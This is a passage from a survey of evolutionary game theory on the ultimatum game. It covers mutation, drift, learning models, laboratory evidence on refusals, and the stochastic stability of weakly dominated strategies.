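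The second attractor also depends on the payoffs. Gale and colleagues considered raising the proposer's payoff from an accepted low offer from 3 to 5. Low offers then become profitable once 40 percent of responders accept them, so $N$ covers only acceptance rates up to 40 percent. Drift towards an even split pushes responders out of $N$, in the same direction as selection. The population goes to $S$ however noisy the responders are.

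They used the same reasoning to explain why Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth had found play consistent with subgame perfection in the Best Shot game but not in the ultimatum game. In the Best Shot game, players contribute to a public good, and only the larger contribution counts. In a two-choice version, the first player gets 0.4 from a high contribution. A low contribution earns the first player 3.7 if the second player then contributes a high amount, and nothing otherwise. As in the minigame, a threat by the second player can support an equilibrium in which the first player contributes. The threat works only if the second player would give in and contribute a high amount at most 11 percent of the time, since $0.4/3.7 \approx 0.11$. Mutants who divide evenly between the second player's two responses push the population far beyond that limit, and only the subgame-perfect equilibrium survives.

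The behavior of the mutants matters as much as their number. If only a quarter of mutant responders accept low offers, the threshold in the original minigame falls from 5.8 to about 0.95. Refusing then survives even if proposers and responders are equally noisy, with a stable point at $y = 0.4$ and a saddle at $y = 0.5$. If mutant responders again divide evenly but only one mutant proposer in ten makes a low offer, the threshold is about 1.2. When the low-offer payoff is 5 and one mutant responder in five accepts low offers, refusing survives whenever $\phi$ exceeds about 2.1. If more than two-thirds of mutant responders accept low offers, no amount of noise can sustain refusing in the original minigame.

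Akdeniz and van Veelen objected mainly to this dependence. In Gale and colleagues' model, mutants choose at random from all strategies, regardless of what the rest of the population does. Selection among responders always favors accepting more offers, so once the population has moved in that direction, the average mutant is more inclined to refuse than the average incumbent. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this a mutation bias, consider it a poor basis for explaining refusal, and prefer mutants that differ only slightly from their parents. The minigame has only two responder strategies and doesn't allow such small changes, so their alternative applies to games with many offers.

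The objection is strong if mutation is supposed to be neutral, because the even split in the minigame is then an arbitrary choice with large consequences. Gale and colleagues supposed instead that the noise comes from confused agents who bring in habits from other games, and in everyday bargaining, refusing a poor offer often makes sense. On that account, a tendency to refuse among the mutants would be part of the explanation. But someone would have to measure that tendency in those other settings, and the even split is only a placeholder until they do.

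The exact form of the selection dynamics matters less. Gale and colleagues argued that a similar attractor exists under almost any dynamics in which growth rates rise smoothly with payoff differences and are zero when all payoffs are equal. This class excludes best-reply dynamics, which respond fully to even the smallest payoff difference. The location of the attractor varies with the dynamics, and so can the threshold. Under replicator dynamics, for example, the threshold falls by half if selection acts twice as fast on proposers as on responders, because low offers then disappear sooner. It also falls by half if an accepted low offer is worth 0.5 to the responder, because a responder who refuses it then loses half as much.

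### Which disturbances should an equilibrium survive?

Gale and colleagues rejected Kohlberg and Mertens's demand for robustness to every small disturbance because a population need not be adapted to disturbances it has rarely or never experienced. They instead started with a source of noise and asked which equilibria would survive it.

The two tests suit different purposes. A theory of what rational players can rely on when they don't know how others make mistakes has good reason to allow for every pattern of mistakes, and $N$ fails that test. A forecast of what people will do after trial and error needs to consider only the mistakes they actually make. If many new responders habitually refuse, $N$'s failure under a different pattern of mistakes is no reason to forecast $S$.

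However, such forecasts need separate measurements of $\phi$ and of the mutants' behavior. Without them, a theorist could choose values that support either outcome. Gale and colleagues conceded that applying their theory requires fitting the noise and the starting point to each setting, which leaves its defenders "ample room for maneuver" when the data disagree with it.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) defended this sensitivity to detail. They argued that if changing the details of a learning model changes the equilibrium it selects, then the setting in which people learn a game can matter too, and a theory of selection shouldn't ignore it. They concluded that theorists must derive their equations from explicit assumptions about how individuals learn. The defence is reasonable but limited, and it increases the need for evidence about learning.

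In *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, Uriarte (2003) objected that Binmore and Samuelson's later work still gave little insight into which disturbances to expect, and proposed a source of drift based on custom. In the model, half of each population pays attention to how common a strategy is. These agents feel less sure of their current strategy when few others use it, and are more likely to switch to another at random.

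This can change the direction of drift. Suppose, for example, that 70 percent of responders refuse low offers, and that the probability of switching is the square of the share of responders who use the other strategy. Refusers then switch with probability 0.09 and accepters with probability 0.49. About 6 percent of the custom-minded responders move from refusing to accepting, while about 15 percent move the other way. Drift therefore increases the share of refusers, whereas it would reduce that share under Gale and colleagues' assumption.

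Uriarte proved that drift of this kind, with suitable parameters, can stabilize pure equilibria that contain ties, however small their component. Refusing could then survive even in the version of the minigame with a payoff of 5. The proofs cover extreme cases, in which payoffs have no influence on the drift. They show how much the assumed source of noise matters, but not which source is right.

### Drift near other components

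In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1999) extended the method beyond the minigame. They argued that drift belongs in the model from the start because small disturbances can determine whether a population stays near a component of equilibria. They also gave a sufficient condition for drift to create strongly stable rest points near a component. Gale and colleagues explained the idea for the minigame, where drift must push the population, along some stretch of $N$, into the region from which selection alone would bring it back to $N$.

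Some games have no threshold at all, and a weakly dominated strategy survives at every ratio of mutation rates. The two-row game used earlier to compare definitions of stable sets is one of them. There the row strategy B does worse than T only against R, and the column population abandons R whenever more than half of the row population uses T. Let $p$ be the share of T, and let mutation pull both populations towards an even split. The same steps as in the minigame lead to

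$$\frac{\delta_{\text{row}}}{\delta_{\text{column}}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

For every positive ratio, this equation has exactly one solution between one half and 1, and the corresponding rest point is stable. With equal mutation rates, about 28 percent of the row population continues to use B as the rates approach zero. If the column population's mutation rate is ten times as high as the row population's, the share is still about 8 percent. Strategic stability, by contrast, allows only the equilibrium in which nobody uses B.

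The index explains the difference between the two games. In the two-row game, at least one rest point must remain near the component because the component's index is 1. The index of $N$ is 0, so the rest points near it can all disappear. When they exist, the stable point counts as $+1$ and the saddle as $-1$, for a total of 0.

### When strictly dominated strategies matter

Biologists and economists also study steady mutation with the replicator-mutator dynamics, in which each strategy's offspring sometimes use a different strategy. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2011) examines the limits of the rest points of these dynamics as mutation becomes rare. If every strategy can arise by mutation, these limits are always Nash equilibria, so they give no positive share to strictly dominated strategies, although they can give one to weakly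 dominated strategies.

Izquierdo and Izquierdo found, however, that a strictly dominated strategy can still affect the limit. The three-strategy game used earlier, in which a weakly dominated strategy survives on every interior path, shows why. In that game, strategy 1 always earns 1, and strategy 2 earns 1 except against the strictly dominated strategy 3, where it earns 0. Suppose mutants appear at a small total rate $\mu$ and divide evenly among the three strategies.

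Let $c$ be the payoff of strategy 3 against the other two, which is zero in the original game. Selection removes strategy 3 at a rate of about $1-c$, so its share settles near $\mu/[3(1-c)]$. That share is also the advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2. In the limit, the share $s$ of strategy 1 balances this advantage against mutation:

$$\frac{1}{1-c} = \frac{1}{1-s} - \frac{1}{s}.$$

In the original game, $s$ is about 0.62, and the weakly dominated strategy 2 makes up the other 38 percent of the population. If $c$ rises from 0 to 0.9, strategy 3 remains strictly dominated, but its mutants last about ten times as long, so strategy 2 meets them more often and its share falls to 9 percent. If we delete strategy 3 at the start because it is strictly dominated, strategies 1 and 2 always earn the same payoff, and mutation alone divides the population evenly between them.

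The limit thus depends on how quickly a nearly extinct strategy continues to decline. Izquierdo and Izquierdo concluded that theorists can't safely delete strictly dominated strategies before calculating the limits of these dynamics. The exact mixture can also determine whether a newcomer spreads. In their ecological illustration, two species do equally well in each other's company, and a third, poorly adapted species is almost absent. A fourth species that does badly against the first but well against the second can spread only if the second is common enough, which depends partly on the rare third species.

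## 1993 to 2025: the ultimatum game in simulations and experiments

Laboratory experiments on the ultimatum game began in 1982, when Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze had 42 people divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered a little over a third of the money on average in the first round and 31 percent in the second. Responders refused two of the 21 offers in the first round and six in the second. *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?* (Vanderschraaf 2025) summarizes the many later experiments. In societies with much cooperation and market exchange, the most common offer is usually 40 to 50 percent, and responders refuse offers below 20 percent about half the time. In some other societies, offers are much lower and responders hardly ever refuse.

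If people care only about money, accepting every positive offer weakly dominates any plan to refuse some of them. The experiments therefore seem to show that weakly dominated strategies survive. The minigame allows only two offers, so it can't be used to test whether selection and mutation would produce the offers seen in the experiments.

### Forty possible offers

Gale and colleagues simulated a game with a pie of 40 units. Proposers can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a threshold, the smallest offer they will accept. Any offer paired with an equal threshold is a Nash equilibrium, but only an offer of 1 with a threshold of 1 is subgame-perfect. Every threshold above 1 is weakly dominated.

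All 40 strategies in each population start with equal shares. The noise works as in the minigame, with confused agents spread evenly over the 40 strategies. Gale and colleagues followed the resulting 80 equations until no share changed in its first 15 decimal places. The table gives the offer that nearly all proposers make at that point.

| Noise among proposers | Noise among responders | Final offer |
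|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

With equal noise in both populations, the final offer is 7 at every noise level tested, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. Responders remain much more varied than proposers. When the offer is 9, many responders would accept less, but enough insist on 9 to make a lower offer unprofitable. Hardly any insist on more, so refusals almost never happen.

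These results are more favorable to refusing than those of the minigame, where responders had to be at least 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* (Van Schoor, 2017) connects the two games by finding a minigame inside the full game for each equilibrium that isn't subgame-perfect. Each embedded game has many variables, but two critical ones behave like the two variables of the simple minigame.

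The numbers differ so much because a proposer who cuts an offer from 9 to 8 gains only 1 unit if the responder accepts but loses 31 if the responder refuses. The cut brings no expected gain if at least one responder in 32 insists on 9, whereas in the minigame a third of responders had to refuse. Mutation can easily supply that many, because among mutants with thresholds of 9 or less, one in nine insists on exactly 9.

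High offers are harder to sustain. At an offer of 30, the proposer keeps only 10, so one responder in 11 must insist on 30 to deter a cut to 29. Among mutants with thresholds of 30 or less, only one in 30 insists on 30. Van Schoor also concluded that lower offers are easier to stabilize, because proposers have more to lose by deviating and mutation pushes towards a larger share of responders who reject anything less.

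Gale and colleagues also let the noise depend on what was at stake, using the formula from the minigame. They tried 16 combinations of its two constants, and the final offer was 9 every time. Responders were between two and three and a half times as noisy as proposers. The upper figure follows from the formula. When the offer is 9, a responder who demands too much loses 9 and a proposer who offers too little loses 31, a ratio of $31/9$, or about 3.4. The assumption that people are careless when little is at stake can therefore be much weaker in the full game than in the minigame.

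### How far to trust the figure of 20 percent

An offer of 9 out of 40 is 22.5 percent, close to the range where real responders begin to refuse. But Gale and colleagues wrote that they were "anxious that our results not be remembered for this number", because other specifications give different ones.

The final offer depended heavily on the starting point. Another 1,600 runs covered every combination of one initial offer shared by all proposers and one initial threshold shared by all responders, with noise that varied with the stakes. If proposers started at 10 or more and responders below 10, the final offer equaled the responders' initial threshold. If both started at 10 or more, the final offer was 10, except in nine runs near the top of the range, which ended at 9. Proposers who started below 10 could reach lower offers if the responders' initial thresholds were very high. So the subgame-perfect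 offer of 1 was one of several possible outcomes, and a generous initial offer fell to 1 only if responders started with low thresholds.

The mutants' behavior also affects the outcome. Final offers fall if more of the mutant responders have thresholds near zero, and rise if more have somewhat higher ones. But when Gale and colleagues gave up to 95 percent of the mutants in both populations the "fair" strategy of 20, the outcome barely changed, because responders who insist on 20 do badly when nearly everyone offers 9, and selection removes them quickly. Drift has a lasting effect only on thresholds at or below the usual offer, where payoffs are nearly equal.

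Gale and colleagues expected laboratory subjects to start with offers above 20 percent. People learn to bargain in settings where refusing can build a reputation for toughness or leave them free to find a better deal, so responders usually have more power there than in the laboratory. This is a plausible reason to discount the runs that start near an offer of 1. It also means that the account of laboratory offers relies heavily on habits from outside the laboratory, which the simulation doesn't explain.

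### What happens in ten rounds, and in a million

The final state of a simulation may be a poor guide to an experiment that lasts an hour. Gale and colleagues therefore also recorded when the shares of proposers making each offer first stopped changing in their first five decimal places. With noise of 0.01 among proposers and 0.0001 among responders, nearly all offers were 9 at that point, although the population eventually moved to offers of 1. The population reached that point after only about 12 opportunities per agent to revise a strategy.

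Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) focuses mainly on this medium run. Each player has a numerical propensity for each strategy and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff earned to the propensity for the strategy used. In the paper's simplified ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 from a pie of 10, and the responder has a maximum acceptable demand. The subgame-perfect demand is 9.

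Proposers learn faster than responders under this rule. Suppose a player's propensities sum to 10, as in their simulations, and are equal across the nine strategies. A proposer who demands 6 and gets it raises the probability of demanding 6 again from 11 to 44 percent. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, which raises the probability of using the same strategy again from 11 to 19 percent. Proposers therefore tend to give up extreme demands before responders learn to accept them.

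Roth and Erev ran three versions of the model from random starting points. The first discarded any strategy whose probability fell below 1 percent. The second credited a small part of each payoff to neighboring strategies, so that players kept experimenting. The third combined experimentation with gradual forgetting. The three versions behaved similarly until about round 10,000. After 100,000 rounds, 9 was the most common demand in only 5 of 100 runs with the cutoff. With experimentation and forgetting, 9 was the most common demand in 12 of 100 runs, and 8 was the most common in another 80. When Roth and Erev extended five runs of this third version to a million rounds, all five reached 9.

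Roth and Erev then compared the models with an experiment in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, in which each subject played ten rounds against different opponents. The most common demand in the first round was half the money in all four countries. By the tenth, it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but it had risen to 60 percent in Israel and was split between 55 and 60 percent in Japan. Roth and Erev estimated the initial propensities from the first two rounds in each country and ran the models from there. In the simulations for Israel, the most common demand typically rose from half to 60 percent by about the fourth round. For Slovenia, it typically stayed at half for more than 1,000 rounds. The models were less successful for Japan, where the shift usually took more than 600 rounds.

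Simulated players using the same rules moved quickly towards subgame perfection in two other games, as did the experimental subjects. These were the Best Shot game and a game in which nine buyers bid for one object, where competition pushed the price almost to the object's full value. This is good evidence that the structure of the ultimatum game slows learning, since neither the rules nor their parameters changed between games. The simulations don't explain why people began by demanding half, because their starting points came from the data.

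Roth and Erev wanted theorists to pay more attention to the medium run, partly because experiments can rarely distinguish models that diverge only after thousands of rounds. Gale and colleagues replied that medium-run predictions depend on fine details of learning that nobody knows, and proposed experiments that are long enough, and have large enough incentives, to reach the long run. Ten-round experiments can't show whether players would eventually stop refusing offers.

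### A stable state with frequent refusals

Refusals almost never happen in the long-run states of Gale and colleagues' model, but in experiments they often continue into the later rounds. Lahkar and Mahanta (2025), in *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame*, found stable states in which refusals continue indefinitely. In their model, agents who revise their strategy try each option a fixed number of times and adopt the one with the higher average payoff. The high offer is half of a pie of size $a$, and the low offer is 1.

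With one trial of each strategy, every path leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. With two trials and a pie larger than 4, almost every path leads to a state in which 53 percent of offers are high and 69 percent of responders accept low offers. In that state, responders refuse the offer in about 15 percent of encounters.

Refusing survives because two trials are a small sample. Suppose a responder meets one high and one low offer while trying refusal, then two low offers while trying acceptance. Refusal earns an average of $a/4$ and acceptance earns 1, so refusal looks better whenever $a$ exceeds 4. The difference comes entirely from luck in the offers.

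With three trials, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is always stable, but if $a$ exceeds 6, there is also a stable state in which 21 percent of offers are high. As the number of trials grows, behavior approaches that of agents who always choose a best reply. The result therefore depends on both small samples and large stakes. The model's fit to experimental data is also limited. With a pie of 10 and two trials, it predicts that nearly half the offers would be only 10 percent of the money, but proposers in most experiments seldom make that offer.

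### Responders without thresholds

Most simulations assume that a responder who accepts one offer also accepts every higher one. Vanderschraaf found that this assumption has a large effect. In a game with a pie of 6 and offers from 1 to 5, it limits responders to five threshold strategies, compared with 32 strategies if they can decide separately about each offer.

Vanderschraaf ran the replicator dynamics from 10,000 random starting points for each version. Without mutation, 35 percent of runs ended at the lowest offer when responders could use only thresholds, and 63 percent did when they could use any plan. With a mutation rate of 0.01 in both populations, these shares rose to about 41 and 100 percent.

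Random starting points and random mutants are drawn from different sets of responder strategies in the two versions, which gives generous offers an early advantage in the version with thresholds. If the five thresholds are equally common, only a fifth of responders accept an offer of 1. A proposer who offers 1 keeps 5 if the responder accepts, and so earns 1 on average. Offering 3 earns the proposer 1.8, the most of any offer. If all 32 plans are equally common, half of the responders accept any given offer, so the proposer earns the most, 2.5 on average, by offering 1.

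In the runs that allowed responders any plan and had a mutation rate of 0.01, everyone ended up offering 1, but only 16 percent of responders would have accepted every offer. Nearly all the others accepted 1 but would have refused some higher offer. Their plans are weakly dominated, but there is little selection against them because proposers rarely offer more than 1. An observer who looked only at the offers would conclude that the population had reached the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

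William Harms had noticed a similar contrast in 1997. According to Vanderschraaf, members of a single population played both roles, and in some games with five possible offers they could use any of the 32 plans for which offers to accept. In a game with five possible demands, the most starting points led to the demands closest to about 91 percent of the pie. When Harms limited responders to setting a minimum acceptable offer, the most successful demand in one set of trials was only 64 percent. He saw no tendency for weakly dominated strategies to be eliminated, with or without mutation.

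It is hard to say which version is more realistic. A rule such as "nothing below a quarter" is much easier to follow than an arbitrary list of acceptable offers, and Vanderschraaf thinks people consider only a few natural strategies. But thresholds aren't the only natural strategies. If responders can also refuse offers that seem too high, as people in some societies do, the results without mutation resemble those for thresholds.

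### Mutants that stay close to their parents

Akdeniz and van Veelen tested how much the full game's results depend on mutation bias, their name for the tendency of random mutants to refuse more than incumbents do. In their version of the 1995 model, the pie has 50 steps, and a mutant moves at most two steps from its parent's strategy. Away from the ends of the range, these local mutations are as likely to lower a threshold as to raise it.

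Offers and thresholds fall sharply under this change, and restoring their earlier averages takes a much higher mutation rate. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's example, the rate is 0.15 when mutants come from the whole range and 0.75 when they are local. At 0.75, mutation has three times the weight of selection in the equations, which is more noise than most defenders of the original model would want to rely on.

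Some refusal remains because, as Gale and colleagues emphasized, some mistakes reduce payoffs more than others. A proposer whose offer falls just below a responder's threshold loses nearly the whole pie, so proposers do better by offering a little more than the average threshold. Responders with high thresholds then seldom face an offer they would refuse, and selection against them weakens.

Akdeniz and van Veelen saw this effect in a related model that David Rand and colleagues published in 2013, in which 100 individuals play both roles. With local mutations and strong selection, the average offer stays visibly above the average threshold when mutation is frequent. When mutants are drawn from the whole range instead, this gap almost disappears, which suggests that mutation bias produced most of the earlier result.

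Akdeniz and van Veelen's critique doesn't apply to the run without mutation. They write that almost every starting population ends at the lowest offer when there is no mutation, but Gale and colleagues' population ended at 9, and most of Vanderschraaf's runs with thresholds and no mutation also ended above the lowest offer. Those outcomes depend on how demanding responders are at the start. The critique therefore weakens the claim that realistic mutation sustains refusing at substantial offers, but not the result that selection alone may fail to remove refusing.

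### Comparing the models with measured thresholds

Average offers are a weak test of these models, since a suitable choice of noise can produce many different averages. Akdeniz and van Veelen instead compared the whole distribution of thresholds. When Gale and colleagues' model with $n$ thresholds is at rest, mutation and selection balance for each one. If both populations have mutation rate $\delta$, setting the equation for the share $y_j$ of responders with threshold $j$ to zero gives

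$$y_j = \frac{\delta/n}{\delta + (1-\delta)(\bar\pi - \pi_j)},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the payoff from threshold $j$ and $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff among responders. A lower threshold never earns less than a higher one, so it can't be less common. The lowest threshold should be the most common, and frequencies should decline from there.

Akdeniz and van Veelen combined eight studies, with about 2,500 responders, that asked people which offers they would accept before they knew the actual offer. More responders set their threshold, the lowest offer they would accept, between a quarter and a half of the money than below a quarter. Zero was far from being the most common threshold.

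They also examined 1,496 decisions by responders who had seen a specific offer. If responders wanted only money but made random mistakes, and made costly ones less often, they would accept an offer of zero half the time, because neither choice pays anything, and accept any positive offer more than half the time. According to the fitted curve, they accept zero only about 26 percent of the time and refuse more often than they accept until the offer reaches roughly 14 percent. Something other than money and random error seems to make refusing attractive.

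A defender of Gale and colleagues could reply that the formula assumes mutants are spread evenly over all thresholds. If confused responders have a habit of insisting on a third or a half, replacing $1/n$ with the frequency of each habit can produce a peak there. The defender could add that subjects in a short experiment may reveal little except the habits they arrived with. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the habits themselves to be explained. If those habits come from settings where refusing benefits the person who refuses, they aren't evidence that weakly dominated strategies survive selection.

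### When refusing is not weakly dominated

Refusing low offers can benefit a responder if proposers sometimes learn what that responder will accept. In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund built a model in which proposers could observe a responder's earlier choices. Each refusal still costs the responder money, but being known to refuse low offers can attract better ones.

The minigame shows how little information this may take. Suppose that proposers learn a responder's plan with probability $s$. They make a high offer to a known refuser and a low offer to a known accepter. If they know nothing, they make a high offer with probability $x$. A refuser then earns $2s + 2(1-s)x$ on average, and an accepter earns $s + (1-s)(1+x)$. Refusing earns more if

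$$s > (1-s)(1-x).$$

If 10 percent of the offers to unknown responders are low, refusing low offers earns a responder more than accepting them once proposers recognize more than one responder in 11. If half are low, the threshold rises to one in three. Accepting no longer weakly dominates refusing, because a responder's plan now affects the offer.

Akdeniz and van Veelen simulated a more flexible version in which the proposers' response to this information also evolves. As proposers recognize thresholds more often, the average threshold rises. Offers to responders whose thresholds are unknown rise too, since those responders might also refuse. If proposers always know the threshold, the bargaining positions reverse, and a proposer does best to match the responder's demand. Information may also come from sources other than reputation. They cite an experiment in which people could predict refusals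 from facial cues with some success.

Another possibility is that responders dislike unfair outcomes. Suppose a responder in the minigame subtracts $\alpha$ from the value of an outcome for each unit by which the proposer's payoff exceeds the responder's. Accepting the low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, is then worth $1-2\alpha$ to the responder, while refusing is worth 0. If $\alpha$ exceeds one half, refusing weakly dominates accepting. The threat to refuse is then credible, and even a rational proposer who knows this makes the high offer.

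A dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain why people refuse offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen point to experiments in which people refused the same division of money at different rates, depending on whether a person or a computer had made the offer and on which other offers the proposer could have made. They argue that commitment fits these findings better, because a threat to refuse can influence only someone who is responsible for the offer.

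Gale and colleagues had a different objection to explanations based on fairness. They argued that a suitable definition of fairness can explain almost any result, and that the origin of the norm remains unknown. They cited an experiment with another bargaining game, in which the experimenters steered randomly chosen groups towards different equilibria. When asked afterwards what was fair, subjects tended to name roughly the division their own group had reached. If feelings about fairness adapt to established behavior in this way, people in a population could at first refuse offers even though refusing is weakly dominated in monetary terms, and later come to value refusing for its own sake.

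## 1993 to 2011: rare mutations in finite populations

In the simulations of Gale and colleagues, the final offer depended on where the population started. In a finite population with random mutations, the starting point has no effect in the very long run. The outcome depends instead on which states are stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time the population spends in them does not shrink to zero as the mutation rate does.

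### Counting mutations

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, introduced this method to the study of games in 1993. In their models, as Binmore and Samuelson describe them, agents normally choose a best response to the information they have, but with a small probability $\mu$ an agent switches to something else.

When mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in states it would never leave through learning alone. Suppose that leaving state A takes three simultaneous mutations and leaving state B takes seven. The probability of leaving A is of order $\mu^3$ per period and that of leaving B is of order $\mu^7$, so the population spends roughly $\mu^4$ times as long in A as in B. If $\mu$ is 0.01, that ratio is one to a hundred million, and as $\mu$ goes to zero, the share of time spent in B approaches one. Learning speeds change the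 constants in front of these powers but not the powers, so the stochastically stable states can be found by counting mutations.

In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the mutation count selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy.

### The minigame with thirty responders

Suppose the ultimatum minigame has 30 proposers and 30 responders. In $N$, where all offers are high, accepters and refusers earn the same, so learning doesn't reverse a mutation that changes the number of accepters by one. A series of such mutations can raise the number of accepters to 21, more than two-thirds of responders. Low offers then pay more than high ones, so proposers switch to them, refusers start to earn less than accepters, and the population moves to $S$.

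Leaving $S$ is much harder than leaving $N$. Proposers do better with high offers only when more than a third of responders refuse low ones, so 11 of the 30 responders must mutate before learning turns the mutants back into accepters. The population can leave $N$ through single mutations but needs 11 together to leave $S$, so $S$ is the only stochastically stable state. This remains true if responders mutate much more often than proposers, provided both rates shrink in proportion. The finite-population model has no counterpart to the threshold of 5.8 in the infinite-population model.

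But the wait for $S$ may be very long. If responders changed only by mutation, and mutants were equally likely to accept or refuse low offers, then about 2 percent of the time at least 21 of 30 responders would accept them. With 300 responders, more than two-thirds would accept them only about two billionths of the time. Stray low offers shorten the wait because they give refusers a reason to switch. How much they shorten it depends on how strongly responders react to one low offer among hundreds of high ones.

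Waits are also long in games with two strict equilibria, where many agents must mutate at once. Binmore and Samuelson found that noise in the learning process can shorten these waits. Their agents sometimes abandon the better strategy, so one mutation may be enough to move them away from an equilibrium, after which they can "muddle" their way to the other. This kind of learning sometimes selects the equilibrium with the higher payoffs instead of the risk-dominant one.

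### A dominated strategy that remains

Refusing disappears from the minigame in the limit because drift leads to a strict equilibrium that is hard to leave, but many games have no such equilibrium. Samuelson posed the general question in a 1993 chapter, *Does Evolution Eliminate Dominated Strategies?* His *Stochastic Stability in Games with Alternative Best Replies* (1994) explains why the answer is often no. If single mutations connect the equilibria in a component, and one of them is stochastically stable, then all of them are. Such a component often includes equilibria in weakly dominated strategies. In some games, the limit may contain only weakly dominated strategies.

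The next game is a simple case in which we can calculate how much of a dominated strategy remains.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

L strictly dominates R, and T weakly dominates B. In every equilibrium, the column player chooses L and the row player may use any mixture of T and B.

Suppose each population has $m$ agents. Each period, one randomly chosen agent from each population gets a chance to revise its strategy. With probability $\sigma$, the agent switches to a better strategy if there is one. With the much smaller probability $\mu$, the agent picks one of the two strategies at random.

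Let $b$ be the share of the row population that uses B. Mutation among row agents changes this share by $\mu(\tfrac12-b)/m$ per period on average. Selection acts only while someone in the column population plays R. A column agent mutates to R with probability $\mu/2$ per period, and B then pays slightly less than T until that agent returns to L. The mutant returns to L at the same rate as each B player switches to T, so about half of the B players have switched by then. Selection therefore reduces $b$ by about $\mu b/4$ per period. The two forces balance when

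$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac12-b\right)=\frac b4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b=\frac{2}{m+4}.$$

The mutation rate cancels out, so B's share does not go to zero as mutations become rarer. B's average share is 14 percent with 10 agents in each population and about 2 percent with 100. Every state from "everyone uses T" to "everyone uses B" has positive probability in the limit, as Samuelson's theorem implies.

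Samuelson also considered choice trembles, which are mistakes in carrying out a strategy and don't change the strategy itself. Trembles eliminate weakly dominated strategies if and only if they become arbitrarily more likely than mutations. In the example, suppose that with probability $\tau$ per period some column agent plays R by mistake, for that period only. Each such period gives B players another chance to switch, and the average share of B becomes

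$$b=\frac{1/2}{1+m/4+\sigma\tau/\mu}.$$

With 10 agents and $\sigma=\tfrac12$, B's share is 12.5 percent if trembles and mutations are equally likely, and about 1 percent if trembles are a hundred times as likely. The share goes to zero only if $\tau/\mu$ grows without limit. This condition is unnecessary for Selten's rational players, but it is needed in a population because mutation restores the dominated strategy between trembles.

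### Backward induction and a single mutation

Rare mutations don't always lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium either. *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1993) studies agents who each have a strategy and conjectures about what others would do. When an agent learns, it corrects its conjectures about the choices it can observe and then plays a best reply. Only mutation changes its conjectures about parts of the game that play doesn't reach.

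Nöldeke and Samuelson first looked for locally stable outcomes. An outcome is locally stable if learning eventually restores it after a small disturbance to any strategy combination that produces it. They proved that such outcomes are subgame-perfect and satisfy a form of forward induction. High offers in the minigame are not locally stable because, at the endpoint of $N$, one more accepter tips the population towards $S$.

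But some games have no locally stable outcome. For a class of games with perfect information, in which players know all earlier moves, Nöldeke and Samuelson proved that the limit always includes the subgame-perfect outcome. The limit can also include other outcomes if the subgame-perfect one fails a strong form of local stability. They illustrated this with a three-player game in which player 3 moves only if players 1 and 2 both continue.

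| Course of play | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both continue, player 3 chooses X | −1, −1, 5 |
| Both continue, player 3 chooses Y | −1, 5, −1 |

X weakly dominates Y for player 3. Player 2 therefore expects X and stops, so player 1 continues and everyone gets 1. In another equilibrium, player 1 stops to avoid a loss, because player 3 would choose Y and player 2 would therefore continue.

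Kuzmics (2004), in *Stochastic evolutionary stability in extensive form games of perfect information*, describes how the population can move from the first equilibrium to the second. In the first equilibrium player 3 never gets to move, so the agents in role 3 can drift until all of them would choose Y, while the other agents still expect X. Then a mutation makes one agent in role 2 continue, which lets the other agents observe what player 3 does. If all the agents in role 2 happen to learn before anyone in role 3, they switch to continuing. If the agents in role 1 learn next, they choose to stop, so player 3 no longer gets to move and Y survives.

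If every agent learns with probability one half each period and each role has 10 agents, this sequence has probability $(1/2)^{30}$, or about one in a billion. With 100 agents in each role, that falls to about $10^{-90}$. But the probability doesn't shrink with the mutation rate, so counting mutations treats the whole escape as a single mutation. Both equilibria keep positive probability in the limit. The result is correct for any fixed population, but it has little bearing on large populations unless the mutation rate is astronomically small.

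### When populations grow

Large populations add another limit, and the order of the limits matters. If the population becomes infinite before we look at the long run, chance disappears and we may be left with only the replicator dynamics. Binmore and Samuelson therefore let time go to infinity first. Where the order of the other two limits mattered, they let the population go to infinity before the mutation rate went to zero. They found that if the mutation rate goes to zero first, a population can get stuck in a state where a strategy has died out by chance.

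Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, let both change together. The model gives each decision point in a game of perfect information its own population. As in the calculation for B, one agent in each population can revise its strategy every period, and selection favors any better strategy, however small its advantage. Agents have no conjectures. Nöldeke and Samuelson's example then leads back to the subgame-perfect outcome even in populations of fixed size. Once more than a third of the agents in role 3 would choose Y, those in role 2 start to continue, which exposes role 3 to selection and reduces Y's share again.

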